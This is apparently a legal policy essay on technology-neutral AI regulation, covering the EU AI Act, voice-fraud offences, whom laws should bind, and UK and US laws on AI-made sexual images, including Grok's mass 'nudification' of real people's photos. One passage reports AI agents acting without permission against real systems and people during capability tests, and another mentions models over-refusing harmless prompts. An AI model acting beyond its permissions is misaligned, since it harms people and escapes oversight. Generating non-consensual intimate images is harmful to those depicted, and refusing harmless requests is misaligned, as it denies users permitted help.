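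*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2015) questions neutrality in copyright law. The US Copyright Act of 1976 uses highly neutral wording, giving owners control over public performances transmitted by "any device or process". Aereo later rented each subscriber a tiny personal antenna and sent them broadcast television over the internet. It built its business on the argument that it was making thousands of private transmissions and no public ones. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, by six votes to three, largely because the service resembled cable television. The words "any device or process" plainly covered the internet, but they did not settle whether the performance was public.

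Almada has turned these complaints into a general theory, developed in several works, including the 2024 paper "Two dogmas of technology-neutral regulation". In his 2024 thesis, *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, he argues that technology-neutral regulation is always delegation, because somebody has to decide how a general rule applies to a particular machine. If the legislature does not decide, it leaves the decision to judges, regulators, standards bodies or the companies themselves. He therefore wants people to spend less time looking for mentions of technology in a law's text and more time asking who holds this power and what limits it. According to ALTI (2026), the Amsterdam institute that hosted a talk by him in June, he finds that such delegation in EU digital law concentrates power and weakens accountability.

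Dickinson could accept much of this and still prefer technology-neutral law. He wants judges to have the power because they decide one dispute at a time and have far less contact with lobbyists than an agency that writes detailed AI rules, which also has delegated power. Almada's questions would still apply to the judges. They can rule only on the disputes that people bring to them, so a risk that has not yet injured anyone will rarely reach a court.

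Ohm's argument also has a weakness, since it relies on legislatures to revisit outdated laws, and they often do not. The Audio Home Recording Act is still on the books, and British security researchers are still waiting for their defence. A legislature that wants to reconsider a law regularly would do better to give it an expiry date than to wait for the technology to become outdated.

Hildebrandt (2013) takes a position in between, arguing that technology-neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for it, because technology itself is never neutral. A general right to privacy may protect people well enough until a new device makes watching them much easier. The legislature then needs a specific rule just to preserve the protection they had before.

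### A rule tied to one technique: genetically modified organisms

The EU's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment dates from 2001. It defines them mostly by how they were made. Their genetic material must have been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The developer of a genetically modified plant needs an authorisation, which is slow and expensive to get. The law exempts *mutagenesis*, in which breeders cause mutations in a plant's own genes. In 2001 this typically meant treating seeds with radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful plants.

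Gene editing with tools such as CRISPR, which arrived about a decade later, also changes a plant's own genes, but at a chosen place. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only techniques with a long record of safe use, so gene-edited plants needed full authorisation. A breeder could sell plants with many random mutations caused by irradiating seeds without that authorisation, but needed it to sell a plant with a single precise edit, even one that radiation might have produced.

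Supporters of the ruling could reasonably say that it applied the law's caution as intended, since nobody in 2018 had decades of experience with edited crops. But the rule continued to distinguish plants by how they were produced, regardless of their characteristics. The Commission proposed a reform in 2023, but negotiators took until December 2025 to reach a provisional deal to treat many edited plants much like conventional ones.

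Laws tied to a technique usually become too narrow, as the Audio Home Recording Act did. But the EU's law on modified organisms became too broad, because it exempted specific old techniques and worded the restriction generally. Drafters of an AI law would make the same mistake if they exempted "spell-checkers and spam filters", because the law would then cover every later harmless tool until somebody amended it.

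### Neutrality in the EU AI Act

The most detailed study of neutrality in an AI statute is Ojanen's, in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. He analysed nine documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the Commission's draft of the AI Act, the final text, a joint paper by three governments, two statements from the technology industry's side and one from civil society groups. He compared how their writers used the idea of neutrality, then asked whether the Act's definition of AI could cover new systems, its rules on risk could anticipate new dangers, and its enforcement could adapt.

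Ojanen found that groups wanted technology neutrality for different reasons. Civil society groups wanted a law that would still protect people's rights after the technology changed, while industry groups wanted room to innovate and compete. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the Act broke with neutrality by covering more than hard-to-interpret machine learning. Ojanen replies, convincingly, that a law aimed at machine learning alone would be more technology-specific.

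His main finding concerns the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which were added to the Act late and are stricter for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Ojanen agrees that the new rules partly broke with technological neutrality, but he thinks the Act would have been severely outdated without them. He concludes that, for a law that has to last, what matters is whether specific wording widens or narrows its coverage.

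The principle is harder to apply to large models because their technical design affects what they can do. A telephone call is much the same whether it travels over copper or glass fibre, so a law about calls can ignore the cable. But a larger AI model may have abilities that a smaller one lacks and that its developer did not plan. A more autonomous model can also act outside the purpose it was deployed for. A law based only on the intended use will miss some of the danger.

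Elsewhere in the Act, technology-neutral wording did little to address emergent risks. Developers of high-risk systems must look for "reasonably foreseeable risks", a phrase that fits any technology but excludes risks nobody could reasonably foresee. Besides leaving detail to standards bodies, the Act lets the Commission update parts of it without a new law, which helps it keep up with technology but gives the elected Parliament less say. Almada's theory would predict these trade-offs.

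Because Ojanen studied texts, his work supports the claim that the model rules widened the law, but it cannot show that they have made anyone safer. He says himself that the Act's resilience is only potential until regulators enforce it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of such rules. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, they argue that computing power and model size are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, and that the law should mainly target uses and effects. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model's size may be a reasonable way to choose which models a regulator should examine first, even if it is a poor guide to what the regulator will find.

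### Three drafts of a rule against voice fraud

Suppose a man calls a retired teacher and sounds exactly like her grandson. He says he has been arrested and needs £4,000 for a lawyer, and she sends it. A legislature wants to make this a crime and has three drafts. They all begin, "A person commits an offence if, dishonestly and in order to gain money or property, they", but each ends differently.

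| The draft continues | A human mimic | A current voice-cloning model | A future tool that simulates the grandson's throat and mouth, with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "use a neural network trained on recordings of another person's voice to imitate that person" | Misses him | Catches some users and misses others | Misses the user |
| "use an AI system to imitate another person's voice" | Misses him | Catches the user | Probably misses the user, depending on how the law defines AI |
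| "pretend to be another person by any means" | Catches him | Catches the user | Catches the user |

The draft about neural networks is the most precise, but it already has a loophole. With many current tools, a company trains a general speech model on many other voices, and the fraudster gives it a few seconds of the grandson's speech to copy. A defence lawyer would point out that the network was never "trained on" the grandson's voice. Drafters who describe a mechanism need to get it exactly right, and even then engineers may change it the following year.

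The draft about AI systems avoids that problem, but it draws an odd distinction. The caller is guilty if he uses AI to imitate a voice but not if he does the imitation himself, even though the grandmother loses the same £4,000 to the same lie either way.

The draft that applies to any means covers all three callers and is close to existing English law. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation to gain money, whatever the method, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Dickinson is right about this case, because existing law in England already covers the fraud and a special offence of AI voice fraud would add little.

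Technology-neutral wording catches too much if the rest of the offence is drafted carelessly. Without the words "dishonestly and in order to gain money or property", the broadest draft would criminalise a radio impressionist. It would also criminalise a woman who pretends to be her elderly mother on the phone to the gas company, at her mother's request, because the company will speak only to the account holder. Without the same words, the draft about AI systems would catch a film studio that recreates an actor's voice with his permission. The most important words in these drafts, like "unauthorised" in computer misuse law, don't refer to technology.

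There are still good reasons to name a technology in some rules about voices. One is that software can call thousands of people in an hour, while a human mimic can hold only one conversation at a time. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. The wording still applied after 33 years because it described the feature that made mass calling possible, a voice with no live person behind it, rather than the machinery of 1991.

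Another reason is prevention. A legislature might want the suppliers of voice-cloning tools to check that the person being copied has agreed. A general fraud offence cannot impose that duty, and a human mimic has no supplier to regulate. But the duty need not mention neural networks or AI. It could apply to anyone who supplies "a tool designed to reproduce the voice of a particular person", which would cover the throat simulator too.

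Suppliers would then want to know what kind of check is good enough. For such problems, Koops recommends legislation on several levels, with both abstract and concrete rules, reviewed periodically. How abstract the rules should be depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. For voice tools, the statute could state the duty and regulations could list acceptable checks. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, note that rules about results are particularly hard for small companies to apply, and that some regulations therefore give examples of technology that complies. A two-person start-up could follow the example, and a larger company could prove that its own method works as well.

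None of the three drafts would work if an AI agent, told only to get an overdue invoice paid, phoned the customer and imitated the voice of the customer's finance director. The words "by any means" would cover the agent's method, but the offence also requires that a person acted dishonestly, and perhaps no one did.

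## Deciding whether to bind users, deployers or model developers

Even if nobody acted dishonestly in the case of the imitated finance director, a legislature could still impose duties on the business that deployed the agent or the company that trained the model. The drafters of every AI law choose whom to bind, sometimes without noticing, because a rule about conduct usually binds the user, while a rule about a product usually binds its maker or seller.

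*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists seven groups that a law could bind: chip makers, cloud computing companies, data suppliers, developers, deployers, users, and the platforms where people buy goods, hire workers or publish work made with a model's help. Curl and Rozenshtein don't favour any group in general. Much of their advice amounts to asking, for each harm, who could prevent it most cheaply, whom the authorities could find and punish, and what useful activity the rule would stop.

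### Cost, enforcement and lost uses

Lawyers call the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the *least-cost avoider*. Under a long-standing principle of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, this party should pay for the harm. A man who deliberately uses a chatbot to write threats is the least-cost avoider, because he can simply stop. If a model invents a drug dose, the developer and the deployer are usually better placed to prevent the mistake than the user, who may not know the dose is wrong.

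It is often less clear who could prevent a harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a person who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions was cheapest. But the law can hold more than one party liable. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that everyone in the chain of production might be liable for the full damage, so that they all have a reason to prevent it.

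The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may also be the hardest to catch. Users can hide behind false names and foreign servers, whereas the leading developers are few, well known and rich enough to pay damages. Research on crime shows that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the sentence. If companies respond in the same way, a government would deter them more by hiring inspectors who can read test results than by doubling the maximum fine.

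A law will discourage something useful whichever group it binds. A developer that had to pay for every misuse of its model would have good reason to make the model refuse any request that sounded risky. Curl and Rozenshtein cite XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects. Language models refused to answer some of them. Vague offences for users could deter journalists who test models for bias, and heavy paperwork for developers favours the large companies that can afford it.

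### Why rules further up the chain are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that rules become less precise as they move up the chain from the user towards the hardware. A limit on chip sales affects medical research as much as weapons research, because a chip's seller cannot control what the buyer computes with it. A developer can be more selective by training a model to refuse certain requests, but it may not know whether a persuasive email is meant for a shop's customers or a fraudster's victims. The email provider can see when one account sends that email to ten thousand strangers in a bank's name.

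Rules that bind model developers suit harms that people can recognise without knowing the circumstances. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, and there are few others because most harms depend on context. A detailed answer about viruses may help somebody develop a vaccine or a weapon. Whether a fake video of a politician is satire or deception depends on how it reaches viewers and how they interpret it.

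Rules that bind deployers can target harmful uses more precisely than rules that bind developers, but a deployer then has to monitor its customers to tell good uses from bad ones. Monitoring costs money and intrudes on customers' privacy, and a two-person company may do it badly.

### The argument that models make poor targets

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a general-purpose model is usually the wrong thing to regulate. They compare it with software built for one task. Programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers or screen tenants all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar worries about discrimination and unexplained refusals. One law can set substantial requirements for all of them, as Colorado tried to do in 2024.

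The same general-purpose model might write a bedtime story that is unsuitable for children, draft a contract that exposes a client's secrets, and debug a program that still contains a security flaw. A rule about the model itself has to leave out the details that make each of these a problem, so it covers mostly technical matters, such as how much computing power the developer used. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

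Wang and colleagues see the same problem in testing. An evaluator can test a program that predicts loan defaults by running it on past loans kept out of its training data and counting the correct predictions. A general-purpose model has no single job with known right answers, so evaluators often give it exam-style questions that may not resemble the work people use it for. Customers also change its behaviour with their own instructions or by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on their own examples). Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

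Courts are also reluctant to hold the maker of a general tool liable for uses it could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Fine-tuning makes liability harder to assign, because the developer's contribution to the finished product is harder to separate from the customer's than a faulty tyre is from a car.

The case for binding developers is that some dangers are in the model before anybody decides what to use it for. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes abilities such as helping with chemical weapons or hacking, and that every product built on the model inherits them. These dangers are also invisible from any single application, and a company that makes a recipe app has no reason to test whether the underlying model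 could help somebody poison a crowd. If every such company ran that test, thousands of them would repeat work the developer could have done once. On this argument, the developer is the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

This slightly overstates how much training determines a model's abilities, because a deployer can add more by fine-tuning the model on specialised data or connecting it to the web. But harm can also occur before there is a product. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers each published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A law that regulates uses would not cover these events unless it treated testing as a use.

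The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical features as a last resort. They would allow these rules only when a technology-neutral rule is impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They accept that catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, can justify them.

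Their "broad but shallow" criticism also applies mainly to using one rule on models to deal with every harm. A duty to test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons binds the developer but is narrow. The criticism is strongest against a general duty to look for unknown dangers. Rules about uses are no better at preventing those dangers, though a broadly worded rule may let the authorities punish somebody afterwards.

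### What twenty jurisdictions have chosen

Most countries face this choice without a leading developer of their own. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, France, Japan, the UK, Kenya and Peru. According to published estimates, no company based in any of them had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Five researchers searched official sources from early June to the end of July 2026. They included laws, unpassed bills, guidance and strategies if the text defined some type of general-purpose AI or dealt with a risk specific to it. From each document they extracted the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded whom each provision bound and what legal force it had. A language model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one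 against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The final set contained 101 documents and 382 provisions.

Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil together had more than half of these, and ten jurisdictions had none. Of the 127 provisions that banned something, 90 banned a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 an outcome. Bans on uses were also more likely to be binding than bans on abilities.

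Fifteen of the twenty binding laws and regulations do not define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues see a mismatch, because governments define the technology most carefully in the documents with the least legal force. But some laws may not need a definition. For example, a law against sending voters forged recordings can work without specifying what kind of model made them.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing. Six were binding, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act, and their detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as the other. However, they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding duty of this kind on a developer.

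These figures show how much law governments have written with general-purpose AI in mind, not how well the law protects people. The researchers left out court rulings, national security law and technology-neutral laws that did not expressly extend to AI. This would exclude England's Fraud Act, even though it covers fraud committed with a cloned voice. They also made one entry for each section of a document, so a long list of mild recommendations can produce more entries than a single strict duty backed by fines.

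The counts also cover only what the texts require, not what happens in practice. Japan had no binding provisions, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random. They also based their categories partly on the EU's own act, which helps explain why the EU looks the most complete.

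### How far sectoral law reaches

Of the 101 documents, 25 governed a single sector, and these contained 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services had the most provisions (21), followed by digital services (17) and criminal law (12). The five financial documents show why governments like regulating by sector. None of them is a statute, but Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable because they came from supervisors with power over the firms they addressed.

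Most governments have relied on existing institutions in this way. Of the 144 official bodies in the study, 113, or 78%, existed before they took on a role in AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators.

Relying on existing institutions limits whom the law can reach, because they usually have power only over the people and companies they already supervise. A bank supervisor can question a bank about the model it bought, but it normally has no authority over the company that trained the model. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions called for an evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four was enforceable. Existing reporting duties also cover only certain events, so there may be no duty to report an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

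Legislatures that amend sectoral laws therefore usually bind deployers and users, whether or not they mean to. Criminal laws against supplying tools built to make sexual images are an exception. Focusing on deployers may still be sensible for countries with no frontier developer. Anton Leicht, a critic of these countries' AI policies, argues that they can achieve more by governing how people deploy models, because the United States will resist foreign constraints on its developers. Schwab and colleagues discuss his argument and find that most of the twenty countries already do what he recommends.

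### A model that helps plan a chemical attack

Suppose a man with a grudge asks a chatbot how to make a toxic chemical and release it in a crowded building. A small company runs the chatbot on another company's general-purpose model, and the man will have to buy his materials from a supplier. A law could bind the man, the company running the chatbot, the model's developer or the supplier.

| Whom the law binds | What the rule could stop | At what point | What the authorities must prove |
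| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The model helping anybody with such a plan, in any product | Before release, and later by updating a model it still controls | It skipped a required test, or released the model despite a bad result |
| The deployer | This man's use of its chatbot | During the conversation | Its monitoring fell below the required standard, or it saw a warning and did nothing |
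| The seller of the chemicals | The purchase | After the planning but before the attack | It sold to somebody without a licence, or did not report a suspicious order |
| The user | The attack, if the police find out in time | From whenever the law treats preparation as a crime | His identity and his intention, beyond reasonable doubt |

The user is the guilty party and already faces severe penalties. In the UK, making or using a chemical weapon can bring a life sentence under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Convicting a user who is still planning an attack is harder. In English law, attempted murder requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and conspiracy requires a second person, and a chatbot does not count as one. The Terrorism Act 2006 covers preparation of any kind, but prosecutors must prove that the user intended terrorism, and a private grudge is not enough. The police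 may never see the user's chat history, and if they do, the user might claim to be writing a thriller. Prison sentences also will not deter a user who expects to die in the attack.

The deployer can see the conversation, so it may be able to stop a user who is planning harm sooner. It can also let useful work continue. For example, a service for laboratories could check who its customers are and then answer questions that a public chatbot refuses. But a careful user would put harmless-looking questions to several chatbots, and no single deployer would see the plan. Schwab and colleagues found no law or guidance in the twenty jurisdictions that made any body responsible for combining reports from different companies.

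Only the developer can withhold the help from everybody at once, and it has to do so before release if it intends to publish the weights. The most relevant test measures *uplift*, or how much the model adds to what people could do without it. Schwab and colleagues found this test in only two of the 136 provisions on testing, neither of them binding. Most of the documents that called for safety tests did not say what result would count as a failure. A failing result is hard to define here because farmers, firefighters and doctors who treat poisoning all need some of the same chemistry. An inspector can easily prove that a test is missing, but an injured person suing the developer would have to show that the model's help made a difference even though the person who caused the injury also had textbooks.

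A rule on sellers works whether an attacker got his plan from a chatbot or a library. British law already requires members of the public to have a licence for certain poisons and ingredients of explosives, and sellers to report suspicious transactions. Wang and colleagues, writing about biological weapons, warn that controls like these rely on dangerous materials being hard to get. If a model suggests a method that uses uncontrolled materials, the attack is still illegal, but the law no longer makes it harder to carry out. Comparing the elements of an offence with the facts would not reveal this kind of gap. Wang and colleagues recommend tracing each step from the intention to the attack, noting which practical barriers existing law depends on, and checking whether AI weakens them.

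British law already binds the user and the seller, so a new rule would probably add most if it bound the developer, with a duty on deployers as a second check. Few governments have written such a rule. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 bans, only one of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although they did not count ordinary weapons laws.

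## Amending criminal law: sexual imagery made with AI

Few governments hold developers responsible for help their models might give a poisoner. More have tried to hold them responsible for sexual images, mostly by amending existing laws. Between 2015 and 2026, the UK extended its offences from sharing intimate images to making them, and then to supplying the software. US states have tried other ways to hold suppliers responsible, and the EU has added a ban to its AI Act.

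### From sharing a picture to supplying the tool

England's first law against sharing private sexual images without consent was the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, which covered photographs and films. Parliament had in mind people who posted real pictures of former partners out of revenge. A man who used a chatbot to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph and sent it around the office would probably have escaped conviction. The Act expressly excluded ordinary pictures that became sexual only because somebody altered them. The prosecutor also had to prove that the man meant to distress his colleague, and he could reply that he meant to amuse his friends and hoped she would never find out.

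The Online Safety Act 2023 fixed both defects. Since January 2024 it has been an offence to share, without consent, an image that shows or appears to show another person in an intimate state, and the basic offence requires no intent to distress. It would apply to the man in the office, but not if he had kept the picture on his own phone.

Parliament closed that gap in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask for one. The image must look like a photograph or film, which excludes pencil sketches, but the offence applies equally to someone who retouches a photo and someone who uses a chatbot. BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on 'Deepfakes' Creation* notes that lawmakers dropped a requirement to prove an intent to harm or humiliate. The Act became law in June 2025, but the offence took effect only on 6 February 2026,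 after ministers signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, the government acted only after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then made it an offence to make or supply *nudification tools*, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The Act became law on 29 April, and the offence took effect on 29 June. The maximum sentence is three years, and a director who agrees to a company's offence is also guilty of it.

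Parliament has kept finding gaps in the law. In February 2026, two ministers explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that the existing provisions covered only the creation of an image that did not previously exist. They did not cover taking a screenshot of a real intimate picture that the sender had set to disappear, so the government tabled another amendment.

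### Images of children

The law on images of children was much broader from the start. Since the 1990s, English law has treated a "pseudo-photograph" of a child, an image that looks like a photograph, in the same way as a real one. Making or possessing a pseudo-photograph was already a crime, so Parliament did not need to change the law to cover people who use AI to make them.

The law on images of child sexual abuse did have a gap for the tools used to make them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply something "made or adapted for use" in creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlike the offence on adult nudification tools, this one covers mere possession. But it did not take effect with the rest, and the official text still showed it as not in force in August 2026.

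The older law was so broad that developers could not safely test whether their models would produce such images, because a successful test would itself create an illegal image. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced powers to authorise AI companies and child protection charities to run these tests. Security researchers, who need a similar exemption from hacking law, have waited far longer for one. It probably helped that the AI testers were working with the government against child abuse, which made their exemption hard to portray as soft on criminals.

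The same announcement came with figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. The charity's reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*. The rise in reports could reflect better detection as well as more abuse.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

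The main federal law in the United States is narrower than its British counterparts. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, added offences to the Communications Act of 1934 for people who publish intimate images, real or forged. For a forged image of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service, without the person's consent
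- a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially, and it is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a child and the publisher meant to humiliate the child or arouse somebody. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

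The harm element avoids the problem with motive in the old English law, because actual psychological or reputational harm is enough. But the requirement that the forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic picture could cause trouble, because a defence lawyer might argue that a visible "made with AI" label takes an image outside the definition, even though the label would do little to lessen the distress of the woman depicted.

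The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty in May 2026. The duty applies mainly to sites and apps where users post material for the public, and it excludes email. If the man in the office had emailed his picture, the woman could not have used the Act to get it removed from her colleagues' inboxes.

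The Act does not give victims a right to sue people who produce or share such images, although Curl and Rozenshtein write that it does, and it does not punish production at all. A victim can receive money under the Act only if prosecutors win a conviction and the court orders restitution. Victims do have a right to sue under an older federal law. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* mentions bills to extend that right to images made with AI, or to create a parallel right for them, which suggests that the older law's application to these images was at best uncertain.

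### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people on request. Under women's posts, they wrote instructions such as "put a bikini on her", and Grok posted the result publicly in reply. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes a widely reported estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 11,000 an hour, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. A separate count by Bloomberg found more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

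On 9 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Journalists soon found that anyone could still make the pictures for free through Grok's website and app. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses this case to explain why a rule should distinguish a model from its interfaces, the apps and websites through which people use it. X had restricted one interface, but the model was still available through the others.

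According to the solicitor Holder, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation, and ministers brought the already enacted creation offence into force. The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

Many of the pictures would have fallen outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act even if it had punished creation. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the older federal law, which requires uncovered genitals, a woman's bare nipple, sexual conduct or something similar. A convincing fake of a woman in a bikini usually shows none of these, so users could humiliate somebody with one short instruction without making an image that met the definition.

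### Deciding which tools to forbid

A rule about suppliers must distinguish an undressing app from Photoshop. In 2025, Tennessee amended its law to cover people who knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools "designed for the purpose" of creating unlawful sexual material. This test works well for an app with a name like Undress Her, because its maker would struggle to claim another purpose.

A ban based on what a tool was designed to do fails for a general-purpose model. An image model learns what bodies and clothes look like because they appear in so many of its training pictures, so it can undress people in photographs without being designed to. Its developer can truthfully say that it designed the model to edit photographs, even if the model undresses people better than an app built for that purpose and has a hundred times as many users. Prosecutors would need evidence such as an internal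 message or an advertisement to prove a bad purpose.

Legislators have tried several alternatives:

| Law | What connects the tool to the harm | Does it cover a general-purpose model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee (2025) | Somebody designed the tool for the purpose | No, without evidence of that purpose |
| UK, child abuse images (2026, not in force by August) | Somebody made or adapted the tool for that use | Usually not, but it covers a version that somebody has fine-tuned for abuse |
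| UK, nudification tools (2026) | A reasonable person would consider that the supplier provides it for making intimate images | Perhaps, if the circumstances make that use obvious |
| Arkansas (2025) | Somebody used the tool to make a deepfake, and its provider or developer lacked "reasonable safeguards" | Yes, if the safeguards were poor |
| Minnesota (2026) | A user can make the image without technical skill | Yes, apparently even if the safeguards were good |

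The British test for nudification tools is the most interesting of these because it does not depend on what the developer privately intended. A jury could consider how the company advertised the model, whether it offered a "spicy" mode and what it did after learning how people were using it. The company then has a defence if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. Hanson and Levitt write that the offence covers AI models as well as apps and websites, and that it applies even when people use a tool for consensual images. A service for consenting adults would therefore have to rely on the defence, presumably by checking that the person in each picture had agreed.

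That defence gives the developer much the same incentive to build safeguards as a horizontal AI statute would. But it covers only one harm, and a developer has no duty if a reasonable person would not see its ordinary image editor as a nudification tool.

Arkansas's law directly addresses safeguards, which suits a general-purpose model better. But Ding and colleagues point out that the state's attorney general can sue only after somebody has used the tool to make a deepfake, whereas Tennessee can act against a purpose-built app before it has any customers.

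### Minnesota's law in court

Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* goes furthest, although it imposes civil rather than criminal penalties. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, which means adding a realistic intimate body part that the original did not show. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the people depicted can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

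The rules never mention AI. To spare conventional photo-editing software, they exempt programs that require substantial skill and judgment from the user. This is clever technology-neutral drafting because it focuses on ease of use, which is what changed after 2017, when anybody could make a convincing fake in a minute. But the exemption may produce odd results, since a user who spends an evening inventing elaborate prompts to get round a model's safeguards might be showing the kind of skill that releases the developer from liability.

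The law also has no exception for people who consent to the picture. It has no defence for a company with good safeguards, though a court might decide that a company which tried hard to stop a user did not "allow" the use. Its list of intimate parts comes from the state's sexual assault law and includes the inner thigh. Minnesota's law could therefore cover many of the bikini pictures that federal law misses, but also a great deal of comedy.

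xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. As MPR News (2026) reported, the complaint included satirical pictures of Donald Trump and Musk himself in scant clothing. The company accepted that Minnesota probably had a compelling interest in stopping individuals from making and distributing nudes of other people without consent. It objected to punishing the platform for helping people make so much lawful material as well.

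On 31 July and again on 4 September, a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law. He found that the public interest favoured the state and that xAI, which waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm. He did not decide the free speech question. By then, before anyone had paid a penalty, the law had already changed how Grok's image tools worked for users in the state, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

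On 2 October a federal appeals court halted the law while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so drafters elsewhere cannot tell which part of the law worried the judges. A consent exception and a safeguards defence would still be sensible additions, because they would address complaints xAI has made without protecting a company that knowingly let its users make fake nude images of strangers.

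### The parts of the chain that the laws miss

Ding and colleagues set out to map everything that helps people make and spread these images. They worked through more than a hundred sources, including academic research, investigative journalism, platform rules and legislation, and sorted the technologies by the job each one does. They ended up with 11 categories:

- training datasets, generative models and the interfaces people use to reach them
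- the sites and services that distribute the images
- communities of makers, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores, which help people find the tools
- developer platforms, which host models and code, and other service providers such as web hosts
- payment processors.

They then read the TAKE IT DOWN Act and 63 laws from 44 American states, and recorded which technologies each regulated. Almost all the state laws targeted individuals who create, request or share images. Only five, or 8%, explicitly addressed companies that provide technology. The California and New York laws cover the sites where images appear, as the federal Act does. The laws in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas cover the tools that make the images, though Texas mentions developers in an exception to its offence. Minnesota passed its law as the researchers were finishing their count, and they read it as covering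 apps and websites but not the underlying models.

The researchers coded what the texts most likely cover, so others could disagree with some of the coding. For example, Minnesota also forbids anybody to advertise a nudification service, which may affect advertising platforms as well as apps. The count leaves out general laws that prosecutors could use against a supplier, such as those on consumer protection or aiding a crime. A missing category is a problem only if regulating it would reduce the number of images, and the study does not measure whether it would.

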